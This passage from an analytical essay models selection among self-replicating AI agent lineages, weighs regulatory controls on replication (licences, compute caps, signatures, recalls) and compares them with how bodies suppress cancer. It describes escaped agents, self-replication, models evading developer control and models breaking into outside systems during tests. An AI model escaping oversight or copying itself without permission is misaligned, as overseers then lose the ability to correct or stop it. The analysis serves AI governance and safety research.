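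A failure that hits a whole lineage at once can reverse this. Copies of a model share weights and often data centres, so a bad update or a power failure could stop all of them. In the simplest version, stopped copies leave no descendants unless people restore them. If people restore only the copies that helped them, helping puts a copy at a slight disadvantage in each ordinary round but gets it restored after a disaster.

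Suppose, as in one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, that copies double in each ordinary round, helping costs 10% of that growth, and a failure strikes on average once in 20 rounds. People restore every helpful copy and no others. Now take 19 ordinary rounds followed by one failure:

- A lineage that never helps doubles every round and is the largest of all until the failure, which destroys it.
- A lineage that always helps grows by a factor of 1.8 per ordinary round and loses nothing in the failure.
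- A lineage in which half the copies help grows by a factor of 1.9 per ordinary round and loses half its copies in the failure.

The half-helpful lineage ends up about 1.4 times as large as the always-helpful one, because 19 rounds of slightly faster growth more than make up for one halving. With these numbers, half is the best possible share.

When people offer restoration and no other reward, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

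$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

with negative values counting as 0 and values above 1 counting as 1. Here $p$ is the chance of a failure in any round and $c$ is the cost of helping, so $p/c$ is 0.05/0.10, or one half, in the example. People restore a helpful copy with probability $s$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is above one half. The ratio $h_A/h_H$ compares how well the lineage can restore itself with how well people can restore it. The two terms after the first correspond to the two conditions that the mechanism needs.

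### Accurate targeting and continued dependence

People have to tell helpful copies from unhelpful ones. If they are right 90% of the time in the example, the share of helpful copies that selection favours falls from 50% to 38%. At about 74% accuracy, it reaches zero. If failures strike once in 50 rounds instead of once in 20, people need to be right about 86% of the time to get any help. Current practice probably falls far short of this. A company whose servers crash restarts all its agents, whether or not they have been good for humanity. This is the case $s = 1/2$, in which selection favours no help.

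The lineage must also keep needing people to restore it. In the example, even perfect targeting fails once a lineage can restore itself about 53% as well as people can, or about 20% as well with the rarer failures. Lineages could reach these levels by putting resources into their own backups. In the example, each unit of resources used for helping yields ten units of restoration under perfect targeting. If a unit used for backups yields more than that, selection removes helping altogether instead of phasing it out.

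Dependence can also fade without new technology. If people can repair only so much after each failure, each copy gets less repair as the AI population grows. A lineage's own limited ability to restore itself then becomes relatively more important, until helping no longer benefits the lineage. The change is permanent only if the population can keep growing without human repair.

Mixing also requires the copies in a lineage to act independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all copies make the same choice each round. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping, and in the example the limit on self-restoration drops from 53% to about 16%.

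Even where both conditions hold, there may still be too little help. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of their parameters, assuming that AI could not restore itself. The favoured share of helpful copies was enough for human survival in only 2.4% of these combinations. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance of survival, but it does suggest that restoration alone is a fragile basis for coexistence.

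Rewarding copies in ordinary times is more promising. When people also gave the copies they chose a reward worth 20% of an ordinary copy's yield, the figure rose from 2.4% to 36%. If the reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favours constant help, even without disasters. At 90% accuracy, and if helping reduces a copy's yield by 10%, the reward would have to be at least 12.5% of the yield. Paying customers already do something like this, so I think the case against a central authority rests more on them than on repairs after a crash. But customers mostly pay for what helps them personally, so the problem of harm to strangers returns.

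### Who pays for the checking?

Telling good agents from bad ones takes work. Lo and Zhao therefore include both humans who check before they restore and humans who restore indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, the checkers do extra work for no extra benefit, so they become rarer. Accuracy then falls towards chance, and selection stops favouring helpful agents.

If checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on what share of people check at the start. Checking is worthwhile only if AI agents are being helpful, and they are helpful only if enough people check. Checking can die out if the share starts below a critical level, but if it starts above that level and AI's influence on people's lives doesn't shrink, checking spreads to everyone. The critical level falls as AI's influence grows, so the outcome also depends on how quickly that influence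 grows.

In the model, checking is a trait that people inherit, and a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years. This is hard to take literally, since people can change their habits much faster than that. But the same problem arises much sooner among firms, because a company that audits its agents thoroughly pays the full cost, while its competitors share any safety benefits.

A testing company can get around this by selling its results, which lets it keep some of the benefit. A government could also pay for inspections out of taxes, as many do for restaurants. It would then be a central authority of a sort, though it could publish what it found without deciding which agents may replicate. Bostrom's million people have the same problem, because each leaves the paying to the rest. His argument and Lo and Zhao's therefore both allow for a body that collects the money. They differ on how much else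 it should do, partly because Lo and Zhao find that heavy penalties can favour agents that evade control.

### What each side needs to be true

Bostrom's argument applies to AI agents only if some harmful trait benefits an entire country, suppressing that trait sets a country back enough to matter within a relevant period, and the countries that suppress it can't protect themselves from those that don't. The argument by Müller and his colleagues requires only that one escaped lineage replicate faster than people can delete it, even if every government is trying to.

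Opponents of a central authority have to assume that the people who choose agents bear most of the harm, or care about the harm to others. They also have to assume that someone will find it worthwhile to check the agents, and that agents will keep depending on human money and repairs. These assumptions could well hold for unreliable customer-service agents but not for agents that can run their own servers.

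The case for a central authority will probably get stronger over time. Agents now run on machines that people own, pay for and restart, so separate choices, made without an authority, have their best chance of working. That chance falls as agents get better at keeping themselves running. Faster growth would also give careful countries less time before their rivals overtook them.

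## What could an authority actually restrict?

An AI agent needs a model, a computer to run it on, and someone to pay for both, so the companies that supply models and computers already decide, roughly, which agents get copied. An authority could hardly inspect every copy, so it would probably work through these companies.

Researchers have suggested several measures an authority could take. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in the abstract that The Living Library reprints, want to gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material and reshape selection pressures. In a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania proposes thresholds on replication rates, a public registry of vulnerabilities in self-modifying code, graded "digital biosafety levels" like those in biology laboratories, and regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out products under supervision.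 Ulrich bases these proposals on scenarios about coding agents that rewrite themselves, companion chatbots that seek resources, and trading bots that operate through their own company. The three scenarios show how such software might gain money and legal leverage without general intelligence, but not how likely that is.

### Today's gatekeepers

Most agents send their requests to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. The agent's owner holds the prompt, memories and tools but not the weights. A new copy starts in seconds but needs a working account, and if the developer closes that account, every copy using it stops. Cloud companies have similar power over agents on rented machines. They also check customers' identity, which was a hurdle for the models that UK AISI tested in 2025. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study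 finds* (2026), success rates in complete replication tests have since risen sharply, so identity checks may now stop fewer agents.

Model providers didn't design their access limits to control evolution among agents. A provider sees accounts and token counts, but one account may run a single agent or ten thousand, and the provider can't tell whether those agents share an ancestor without reading its customers' prompts. It also earns money from every extra copy, which gives it a financial reason not to limit copying.

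A developer can miss incidents even when it searches for them. After its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. A company that overlooks a break-in for half a year could also overlook a model copying itself, though the models in these incidents weren't doing that.

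No provider controls access when someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a demonstration of self-spreading software that used only open-weight models, so no provider could monitor it or cut it off.

### Permission to copy

The most direct restriction is to require a licence to start a copy. An authority could license developers, companies that run agents, or individual agents. Licensing developers needs the fewest officials. The experts who chaired the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice for AI models assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They backed a proposal for 100 staff in the European Commission's AI safety unit.

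From January 2027, New York will have a rule that resembles a licence. Its RAISE Act applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Under the amendments in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It includes nothing about agents or copies, and the developer doesn't have to pass a test. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any fees it owes. Even for the smallest company covered, the daily penalty is less than 0.1% of daily revenue.

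Registering agents would come closer to controlling replication. Each agent would carry an identifier, and computers would be set to run only agents that have one. The EU code mentions identification as one of several techniques for making groups of agents safer, but companies may choose others. A compulsory register would also need a definition of "agent", and the European Commission notes that no legal definition exists. Suppose an agent starts five helper agents for an hour's work and then deletes them. Registering all six would fill the register with agents that no longer exist, while registering only the first would leave the copying unrecorded.

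Restrictions on copying weights are much further along. Companies that sign the EU code agree to keep an internal registry of every device and location where they store the weights of unreleased models. They also agree to set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage, and to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out. The registry does track copies, but the company keeps it, and it counts stored files rather than running agents, even though one file can serve a million agents.

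The duty to protect a model's weights ends when the company publishes them, and it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption for less capable models makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. It makes less sense for preventing replication, because a model doesn't have to be among the most capable to help copies spread, as Zhou and Freeman's tests on household devices showed.

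### Limits on computing power

An authority could instead ration the computing power that copies run on. It would need usage figures from cloud companies and data centres, most of which already have them for billing. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request information from model developers to assess their compliance with the act. The Commission could perhaps ask how many copies are running, if it could tie the question to compliance.

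Existing legal thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, not on how many copies are running. EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text AGORA reproduces, uses the same threshold as New York, 10<sup>26</sup>. Running ten million copies of a model instead of a thousand doesn't change whether it meets these thresholds, and the state laws don't cover a model below theirs, however many copies are running.

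A limit on running copies would also have to apply to the right unit. If the authority capped the total number of agents at a million, A in the two-type model from the first section would still leave 1.10 copies for every 1.05 that B leaves, so A would replace B at the same rate as before. A cap for each operator would weaken selection among companies by stopping one from crowding out another, but it would not change selection among agents. A would still take over if every company filled its allowance with A.

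Only a cap for each lineage would stop that, and its effect depends on how a lineage is defined. If all agents built on one model belong to the same lineage, the rule caps the developer's market share. If every new prompt starts a lineage, an owner can get a fresh allowance by rewording the prompt. Caps for each operator are easier to define, though a company could split itself in two to get a second allowance. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prevent similar evasion by adding up the revenue of affiliated companies, and a rule on computing power could add up their computing power in the same way. Operators could also buy and sell their allowances, as fishing companies do with catch quotas.

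Ulrich's replication-rate thresholds would limit how fast agents copy themselves rather than how many there are. The idea comes from epidemiology, where R<sub>0</sub> is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If it is below one, an outbreak dies out. For ordinary agents, such a threshold would cap fitness. A cap of 1.05 copies per round would eliminate A's advantage over B. A cap of 1.07 would leave some of it. If A started with one copy for every thousand of B, it would then need about 366 rounds to match B's numbers, instead of 148 without a cap. The authority wouldn't have to know which type was harmful, but it would have to count each type's copies, and the cap would slow useful agents too.

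The natural limit to set on escaped agents is an average of less than one successor each per round, counting the agent itself if it survives. Cadotte (2026) proves in *Evolutionary AI Control* that this isn't enough if a growing population of authorized agents keeps producing escapees. If each escaped agent leaves 0.8 successors on average, the escaped population levels off at 50 when ten agents escape each round, and at 500 when a hundred do. The reproduction rate is the same in both cases, so an authority would also have to track and limit how many agents escape.

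Measuring the rate before release is hard. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of five computer tasks, scores each model on its ability to make a running copy of itself and on how well that ability persists in different computing environments. A regulator could set a threshold on such a score, but the number of copies an agent leaves also depends on its instructions and on who gives it access. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, object that earlier studies mainly tested agents that had direct orders to replicate. They evaluate the risk in realistic deployments instead, which is closer to what a regulator would want to know.

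### Control of inheritance

An authority could also try to control what copies inherit. Rana and Singh make the most concrete proposal. They want developers of "high-impact" agents to keep lineage records that cover prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, deployment settings and the reward models used in training. They would then tie permission to release an agent to six conditions:

- The agent can't obtain cloud computing on its own.
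- It can't deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant carries a signature that someone can revoke.
- The agent runs in a sandbox, isolated from other systems.
- An independent log records its high-risk uses of tools.
- It passes shutdown tests, fixed in advance, that check whether it still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions.

Rana and Singh call these thresholds, but they give no numbers and don't specify which systems count as high-impact or who would check. A developer would still have a much better idea of what to do than if a regulator simply asked for complete control of replication.

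A digital signature shows whether an agent's files have changed since the developer signed them. The developer uses a secret key to compute a short code from the files. Anyone can check the code against the files, and the check fails if even one character has changed. To revoke a variant, the developer adds its signature to a public list of cancelled signatures. A computer that checks both the signature and the list will refuse altered and revoked agents. How well this works depends on the rules for the computers, since one that skips both checks will run any agent.

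An agent's notes are harder to control than its prompt because they change as it works. If a company runs 10,000 agents and each updates its notes a hundred times a day, they produce a million new versions daily. Software could sign them all automatically, but the signature would then show only where a version came from, not that anyone had judged it safe. If the developer signs just the weights, prompt and tools, the notes can still vary. Inherited notes made copying much more reliable in the Anthropic test, so this gap could be large. Wiping the notes regularly would close it, but the agents would lose whatever useful things they had learned.

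Other controls depend on lineage records, though the records don't weaken selection by themselves. If one variant turns out to cheat customers, a record of its descendants shows which other agents to examine. A cap on lineages also can't work without lineage records.

Parts of such a record exist. Companies that sign the EU code must describe the versions of each model they offer and give its system prompt to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. But the code doesn't cover the prompts, memories and tools that customers add when they build systems with these models, and those probably vary the most.

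### Changing what pays

Taxes and liability would change how much money an agent makes for its owner without restricting copying itself. Existing tax offices and courts could administer them with few changes.

To change selection, a tax has to fall more heavily on the agents that the authority wants fewer of. Suppose agent A leaves 1.1 copies per round and agent B leaves 1.05. A tax that cuts every agent's copies by 10% reduces these to 0.99 and 0.945. Both populations then shrink, but A's still grows relative to B's as fast as before. Bostrom's tax on outsourcing avoids this problem because it falls only on those who outsource. To tax a trait such as dishonesty, the authority would first have to find out which agents were dishonest.

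Liability doesn't require anyone to identify harmful agents in advance. If a victim sues and the owner has to pay, the owner has a reason to run fewer copies of that agent. This could help with harm to strangers, which buyers have little reason to care about. But the victim has to notice the harm and trace it to an owner who can pay, so liability also favours agents whose harm nobody notices.

Neither California nor New York has made much use of liability. According to the California State Senate's press release, SB 53 creates no new liability for harm by AI systems. New York's act doesn't let private individuals sue over violations, although they keep any rights they have under other laws. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for failures such as not reporting an incident or not following the company's own safety plan. These fines encourage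 compliance but have little effect on which customers' agents spread.

An authority could also bar agents from owning property or holding accounts. An agent that can't pay for a server depends on a person who can, and that person can stop paying. Banks' identity checks already have some of this effect, though their purpose is to identify human customers. Agents can get around the checks by using cryptocurrency or by acting through a company. Ulrich's trading bots, for example, work through a limited liability company whose rules are partly computer code, and the company holds the account. A ban on agents' accounts would therefore have to cover companies that no person really controls.

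### Recall and shutdown

A recall applies to copies that are already running. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the AI Office may hold talks with the developer first. Companies that sign the EU code also commit to withdrawing or recalling a model themselves, where necessary, if they judge its risks unacceptable.

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, but that stops every agent built on the model, including the harmless ones. Recalling a single variant would do less damage, but requires the signatures and lineage records that Rana and Singh propose. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can stop offering them but can't delete the copies.

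Early recalls are also much less disruptive. In the two-type model, recalling A at round 50 removes about one agent in a hundred. Recalling it at round 200 removes more than nine in ten, and by then many businesses might depend on A. Regulators often wait for clear evidence of harm, but if a type spreads slowly, that evidence may appear only after the type has become common.

The delay is more dangerous with an escaped agent. Companies that sign the EU code have five days to report a model that has copied its own weights out of secure storage. In that time, one copy would become about three if the copies doubled every three days, or 32 if they doubled daily. The five days start when the company learns of the escape, so the copies could already have multiplied by then.

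### What the law says about replication

The EU code and the two state laws cover the risk that a model's ability to replicate might create, or some of the harm that might follow. None of them limits how many copies of an agent may run, requires permission to start one, or forbids an agent to copy itself.

The EU goes furthest. *Recital 110* of the AI Act mentions models that copy themselves among the risks that deserve attention, but a recital explains a law and imposes no duties. The code of practice lists the ability to self-replicate as a possible source of systemic risk, and includes self-replication in its description of how people might lose control of a model. A company that signs the code must assess that risk before it puts a model on the market, and must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and signing is voluntary,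 since developers may comply with the act in other ways.

SB 53's definitions and main duties don't mention self-replication, and neither does the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. It includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The theft or escape of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If an agent copied itself to a thousand servers, its developer wouldn't have to tell either state unless someone was hurt or the agent had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

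Developers' policies differ in how they treat self-replication. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, classes "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a research category, a label for abilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for formal tracking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls, but the definition doesn't mention replication. An Anthropic risk report from early 2026 assesses several pathways to harm, including one in which a model escapes and then operates on its own.

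## How do bodies stop their own cells from competing?

Nobody has tried most of these restrictions on AI agents, but animals have restrained competition among their own cells for hundreds of millions of years. These cells meet Lewontin's conditions because cell division sometimes introduces mutations (changes in the DNA) that daughter cells inherit, and a few of these make a cell divide faster or survive longer. Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, analysed cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers and found that each cell gains about 18 single-letter changes a year. By the age of 60, each cell has roughly a thousand, and these differ from cell to cell.

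*Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton and colleagues, preprint) describes the body as a cooperative system in which cells limit their own replication, and cancers as the cheaters that such systems are prone to. Most animals still reach adulthood without cancer, because several mechanisms each weaken one of the conditions for selection.

### Seven restraints on cells

**Starting from a single cell** reduces variation among a body's cells. Nearly every animal grows from one fertilized egg, so its cells are almost identical at first. If a body grew from a few dozen of its parent's cells instead, a fast-dividing mutant that filled half the parent's tissue would almost certainly be among them and would keep spreading in the child. With a single founding cell, the child is either all mutant or all normal, and a mutant that can't build a working body dies out. Starting from one cell is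 like resetting agents to a standard version, except that it resets the whole population at once.

**Early separation of the germ line** weakens heredity. Only eggs and sperm pass DNA to the next generation, and in mammals the cells that produce them separate from the others early in embryonic development. A mutant skin cell may leave a billion descendants, but they die with the body, so any cancer in the next body has to evolve anew. Selection can still happen within the germ line. Neville and colleagues sequenced sperm and found extensive selection for certain mutations, which children can inherit (listed in Slaughter 2026, *Article Watch*).

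**Stem-cell hierarchies** also weaken heredity. In skin and the lining of the gut, a small number of long-lived stem cells produce the replacements for worn-out cells. These replacements divide a few times, specialize and fall off with their mutations, usually within weeks. A mutation can leave a lasting lineage only if it arises in a stem cell or turns another cell back into something like one. Some stem cells also live in small, separate groups, which limits how far a mutant can spread. According to *The somatic mutation landscape of normal gastric epithelium* (2025), the cells in each gland of the stomach lining descend from a single cell, so a mutant can take over its own gland without spreading to others.

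**Limits on division** cap how many descendants a cell can leave. Telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, get shorter as a cell divides, and the cell stops dividing when they get too short. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild them, but many large animals suppress it in most of their cells. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, cites a comparison of 15 rodent species in which the larger ones suppressed telomerase more. Most human cancers get around the limit by switching telomerase back on. The limit also has to be tight to help much, because a cell with 30 divisions left can still produce about a billion descendants, compared with about a million for a cell with 20 left. A software version might allow an agent's descendants 20 rounds of copying before the owner had to start again from an approved original.

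**Programmed cell death** removes variants before they can multiply. A cell with badly damaged DNA can destroy itself through a process called apoptosis. This helps protect the body against cancer, but it also kills many cells that would never have caused it.

**Tumour-suppressor genes** reduce the supply of dangerous variants by increasing the number of mutations a cell needs before it can grow freely. The best known, TP53, encodes p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage and can trigger apoptosis (programmed cell death). A cell usually has two working copies of a tumour-suppressor gene, so disabling the gene completely takes two mutations.

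**Immune surveillance** lowers the fitness of mutants that immune cells can recognize. Immune cells move around the body and kill cells that carry abnormal proteins on their surface. Transplant patients, who take drugs that suppress the immune system, get several kinds of cancer more often than other people. This is the restraint most like outside inspection, and it has the same weakness, since a mutant that looks normal gets through.

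### Why several barriers work better than one

Nunney uses a simple model to estimate how much protection a large animal needs. When the risk is small, the chance that an animal gets a particular cancer during its reproductive life is about

$$p = C(ukT)^M,$$

where $C$ is the number of stem cells in the tissue, $u$ is the mutation rate per division, $k$ is the number of divisions per year, $T$ is the number of years, and $M$ is the number of mutations that a cell needs to become cancerous.

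The rock hyrax is a 3-kilogram relative of the elephant. For bowel cancer in the hyrax, Nunney's figures imply about 10 million stem cells, a $ukT$ of about 0.003, and four necessary mutations, which give a risk of about 0.1%. If the hyrax had an elephant's weight and 65-year reproductive life, it would have about 13 billion of these stem cells, $ukT$ would rise to 0.019, and the formula would give about 1,700 bowel cancers per animal.

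The elephant could return to a 0.1% risk by cutting its mutation rate 36-fold, or by requiring about four more mutations for cancer to develop, which two extra tumour-suppressor genes would provide. Each of those genes would cut the risk by a factor of nearly 2,800. For liver cancer, which needs only two mutations in the model, the mutation rate would have to fall 217-fold. Nunney therefore thinks that large animals are much more likely to have added barriers than to have relied on a lower mutation rate alone. Some have done a bit of both. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) attributes much of the bowhead whale's cancer resistance to unusually good DNA repair.

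The risks multiply like this only if the barriers fail independently. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome inherit a faulty copy of TP53 in every cell, so all their cells start closer to cancer. Copies of one AI model could share a flaw in the same way. Ten safeguards that all depend on the model reporting honestly might give little more protection than one.

### How often cancer wins

Much of the evidence on other species comes from zoos, which examine most of their animals after death. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) analysed 11,840 post-mortem records from 191 species. Cancer contributed to more than 10% of deaths in 41 species, and to 57% in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. The study found no cancer deaths in 47 species, including the blackbuck antelope (196 animals) and the Patagonian mara, a large rodent (213 animals). For some of the other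 species, this is probably because the samples were small. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 20 animals would contain no cancer deaths about a third of the time. Zoo animals also get medical care and have different diets from wild ones, so these rates may not hold in the wild.

Body size explained less than 1% of the differences in cancer between species. This is surprising, because an animal with more cells has more places for a cancer to start. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet they don't get vastly more cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

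Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates how steep the increase should be if all cells were equally risky. If each cell had a one-in-a-million chance of turning cancerous, about 1% of animals with 10,000 cells would get cancer, and about 95% of animals with three million. Longer lives make the expected difference larger still. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, uses a formula in which risk rises in proportion to body size and to the sixth power of lifespan. By that formula, an elephant should have more than a million times a hyrax's risk, but about 4.5% of each get cancer. (Lynch's own figure is 13 million, but it contains a slip: 4,800 kg divided by 3.6 kg is 1,333, not 13,333.)

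### Is there still a paradox?

In early 2025, Butler, Baker and colleagues reported in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* that larger species do get more cancer. They studied 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and modelled the number of tumours in each species instead of the proportion of animals with tumours. Simons accepts the increase but points out that it is small, with cancer rates rising from about 2.5% to about 7% while body mass rises roughly 3,000-fold.

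Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto never predicted that cancer rates would be the same at every body size. The puzzle was that cancer rates don't increase nearly as much as cell numbers do, and that is still true. This seems right, although the preprint by Compton's group had described an increase in cancer with body weight as "contrary to Peto's Paradox".

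A second disagreement is about how the protection evolved. Butler and colleagues found fewer malignant tumours, for a given body size, in birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly. They estimate that fast size change cut the Asian elephant's expected rate by 56%, to that of an animal a tenth of its size. In *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology* (2026), Compton's group reanalysed the data with a different model and found no such link. They also object that the measure of fast change treats shrinking and growing alike, though a species that recently shrank might still have the strong defences of its larger ancestors.

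In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with a method that accounts more fully for small samples. Among mammals, heavier species had slightly higher rates of malignant tumours in one dataset and slightly lower rates of death from cancer in another. They concluded that the data can neither confirm nor reject the paradox.

This dispute makes little difference to whether suppression can work in a large population. Whether cancer rates stay flat or nearly triple over a 3,000-fold range in size, each cell in a large animal must be much less likely to become cancerous than each cell in a small one. Each AI agent would likewise have to become less likely to start an escaped lineage as the number of agents grew. If each agent had a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting one, a thousand agents would produce one escaped lineage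 every thousand years on average, while a billion agents would produce a thousand every year.

### The elephant's extra genes

Elephants seemed to show how a large animal solves this problem. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016) found in *TP53 copy number expansion* that the African elephant has one normal TP53 gene and 19 extra copies called retrogenes. Elephant cells destroyed themselves after less DNA damage than the cells of related species. This response depended on the retrogenes, and adding them to mouse cells made those cells more sensitive to damage too.

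Nunney doubts that elephants evolved all 19 copies for this purpose. The original retrogene was already broken before it multiplied, and 14 of the copies now encode at most 88 of the normal protein's 390 amino acids. The pattern of copying fits random accumulation, with no sign that elephants with more copies did better. One or two copies may still help, and according to the model an elephant needs about that many extra tumour-suppressor genes. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* (2023) provides some evidence that a copy can help, by examining how one of them can trigger cell death.

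It is also unclear how often elephants get cancer. *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma* cites an estimate, based on 644 captive elephants, that about 5% die of it, compared with up to 25% of humans. But Compton and colleagues note that about 41% of Asian elephants have a tumour, and that estimates for malignant ones range from 0.4% to 14.6%. Researchers found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of 8%.

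### Mutants in healthy tissue

Cells still compete even when cancer rates are low. Martincorena and his colleagues saw this when they sequenced healthy skin and oesophagus (Martincorena, 2019, *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues*). By middle age, about one in four cells in sun-exposed skin carried a mutation in a cancer gene that had helped it spread. In the oesophagus, such mutants covered most of the surface, with several hundred clones (groups of cells descended from one mutant) per square centimetre. In most of the middle-aged and older donors, more than 30% of cells had mutations in a gene called NOTCH1, and 5–20% had mutations in TP53.

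Bodies therefore allow a lot of selection among their cells, but mostly prevent it from reaching the combinations of mutations that cause cancer. Most of these cells carry at most one cancer-driving mutation, and each clone is small, so there are few cells in which the next one could arise. A clone a thousand times larger would give the next mutation a thousand times as many cells to arise in.

Some mutant cells that outcompete their neighbours may protect the body. NOTCH1 mutations are common in the healthy oesophagus but appear in only about 10% of oesophageal cancers. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (2023) reports that, in mice, cells with these mutations spread through ageing tissue but impair tumour growth. *The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* describes another mouse experiment in which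 most newly formed tumours disappeared because the surrounding tissue outcompeted them. *Decoy fitness peaks, tumor suppression, and aging* (Higa and DeGregori, 2019) suggests that harmless but successful mutants can hold back malignant ones until old age.

Martincorena proposes that doctors might one day help benign clones crowd out riskier ones. An authority could similarly encourage safe agents that are cheap and useful enough to leave little room for others. That would redirect selection without stopping it. But a clone that prevents cancer may still function poorly, and Martincorena thinks the spread of mutant cells may contribute to ageing.

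Whether a mutant cell spreads also depends on the tissue around it. *Cancer as a disease of old age* (2020) describes experiments in which low doses of radiation favoured mouse cells that had lost TP53, while healthy young tissue gave them no advantage. Similarly, a regulator who tested an agent only in a well-run company might miss that it could spread in a badly run one.

### Cancers that outlive the body

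An ordinary cancer dies with its host, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses a few that survive by passing from one animal to another as living cells. One spreads among dogs, others among Tasmanian devils, and several among clams and other shellfish. The dog tumour began in a single animal thousands of years ago, and its cells have been mutating and undergoing selection ever since, as a lineage separate from their hosts.

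The germ line normally keeps a cancer's adaptations from passing to another body, but these cancers can infect new hosts and so accumulate adaptations over many of them. Such cancers are rare, partly because tumour cells need a way into another animal and then have to survive its immune system. The dog tumour spreads during mating, and devils pass theirs on by biting. AI agents can move between machines much more easily, so shutting down the infected "body", such as one company's servers, would work only if it happened before any copy left.

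### How far the comparison goes

A body's controls are mostly spread out. No organ counts cells or approves each division. Each cell carries its own copy of the tumor-suppressor gene TP53, and immune cells act locally. Still, every cell inherits its rules from the same fertilized egg, so this is a bit like millions of machines enforcing one technical standard on themselves. The comparison supports building checks into every computer that runs agents more than it supports sending every decision to a central authority.

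Selection among bodies also produced these controls by trial and error, and a body that failed to control its cells usually did no harm to the others. If an uncontrolled population of agents spread worldwide, there might be no unaffected system left in which to apply the lesson. Regulators can at least reason about a failure before it happens, which natural selection can't do.

A body's defences also only have to last until it has finished reproducing. Selection does little to prevent cancer after that, when it becomes common. If risk rises with the sixth power of time, as in Lynch's formula, a system with a 1% chance of failing within one lifetime has nearly a 50% chance of failing within two. Bodies avoid this because each new body starts from a single cell. An authority's controls would have to work indefinitely, so it would need either better controls or regular fresh starts from approved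 versions.

### Selection imposed from outside

The closest biological parallel to an outside authority is what the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey calls ecological scaffolding. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he asks how groups of cells could begin to evolve as units before they could reproduce as groups. He answers that the environment can at first provide the means of reproduction.

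In a hypothetical pond, cells get enough oxygen only at the surface, and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When a mat gets too heavy, it collapses, and a cell from another mat settles on the empty reed. The cells have no tendency to cooperate, but the mats differ, die and leave offspring that resemble them. The spacing of the reeds has therefore shifted selection from cells to mats. Cells that divide quickly but produce short-lived mats lose out to slower cells whose mats last long enough to seed new ones.

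Rainey reports an experiment on this principle by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They used two strains of a bacterium that were identical except that one glowed green and the other red, and the green strain grew slightly faster. They put an even mixture, which looks yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 wells and started two new wells from each of the rest, using about 100 cells for each new well. When they chose the surviving wells at random, green had taken over completely after 35 cycles. When they kept the 30 wells closest to an even mixture, the yellow communities persisted.

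Chance made this possible by making the new wells differ a little. A sample of 100 cells from an even mixture often contains 45 or 55 green ones. The experimenters kept the best wells, where luck had offset green's advantage. They kept the groups apart, measured one trait of each group and decided which groups could reproduce, without ever slowing the green strain or removing individual green cells.

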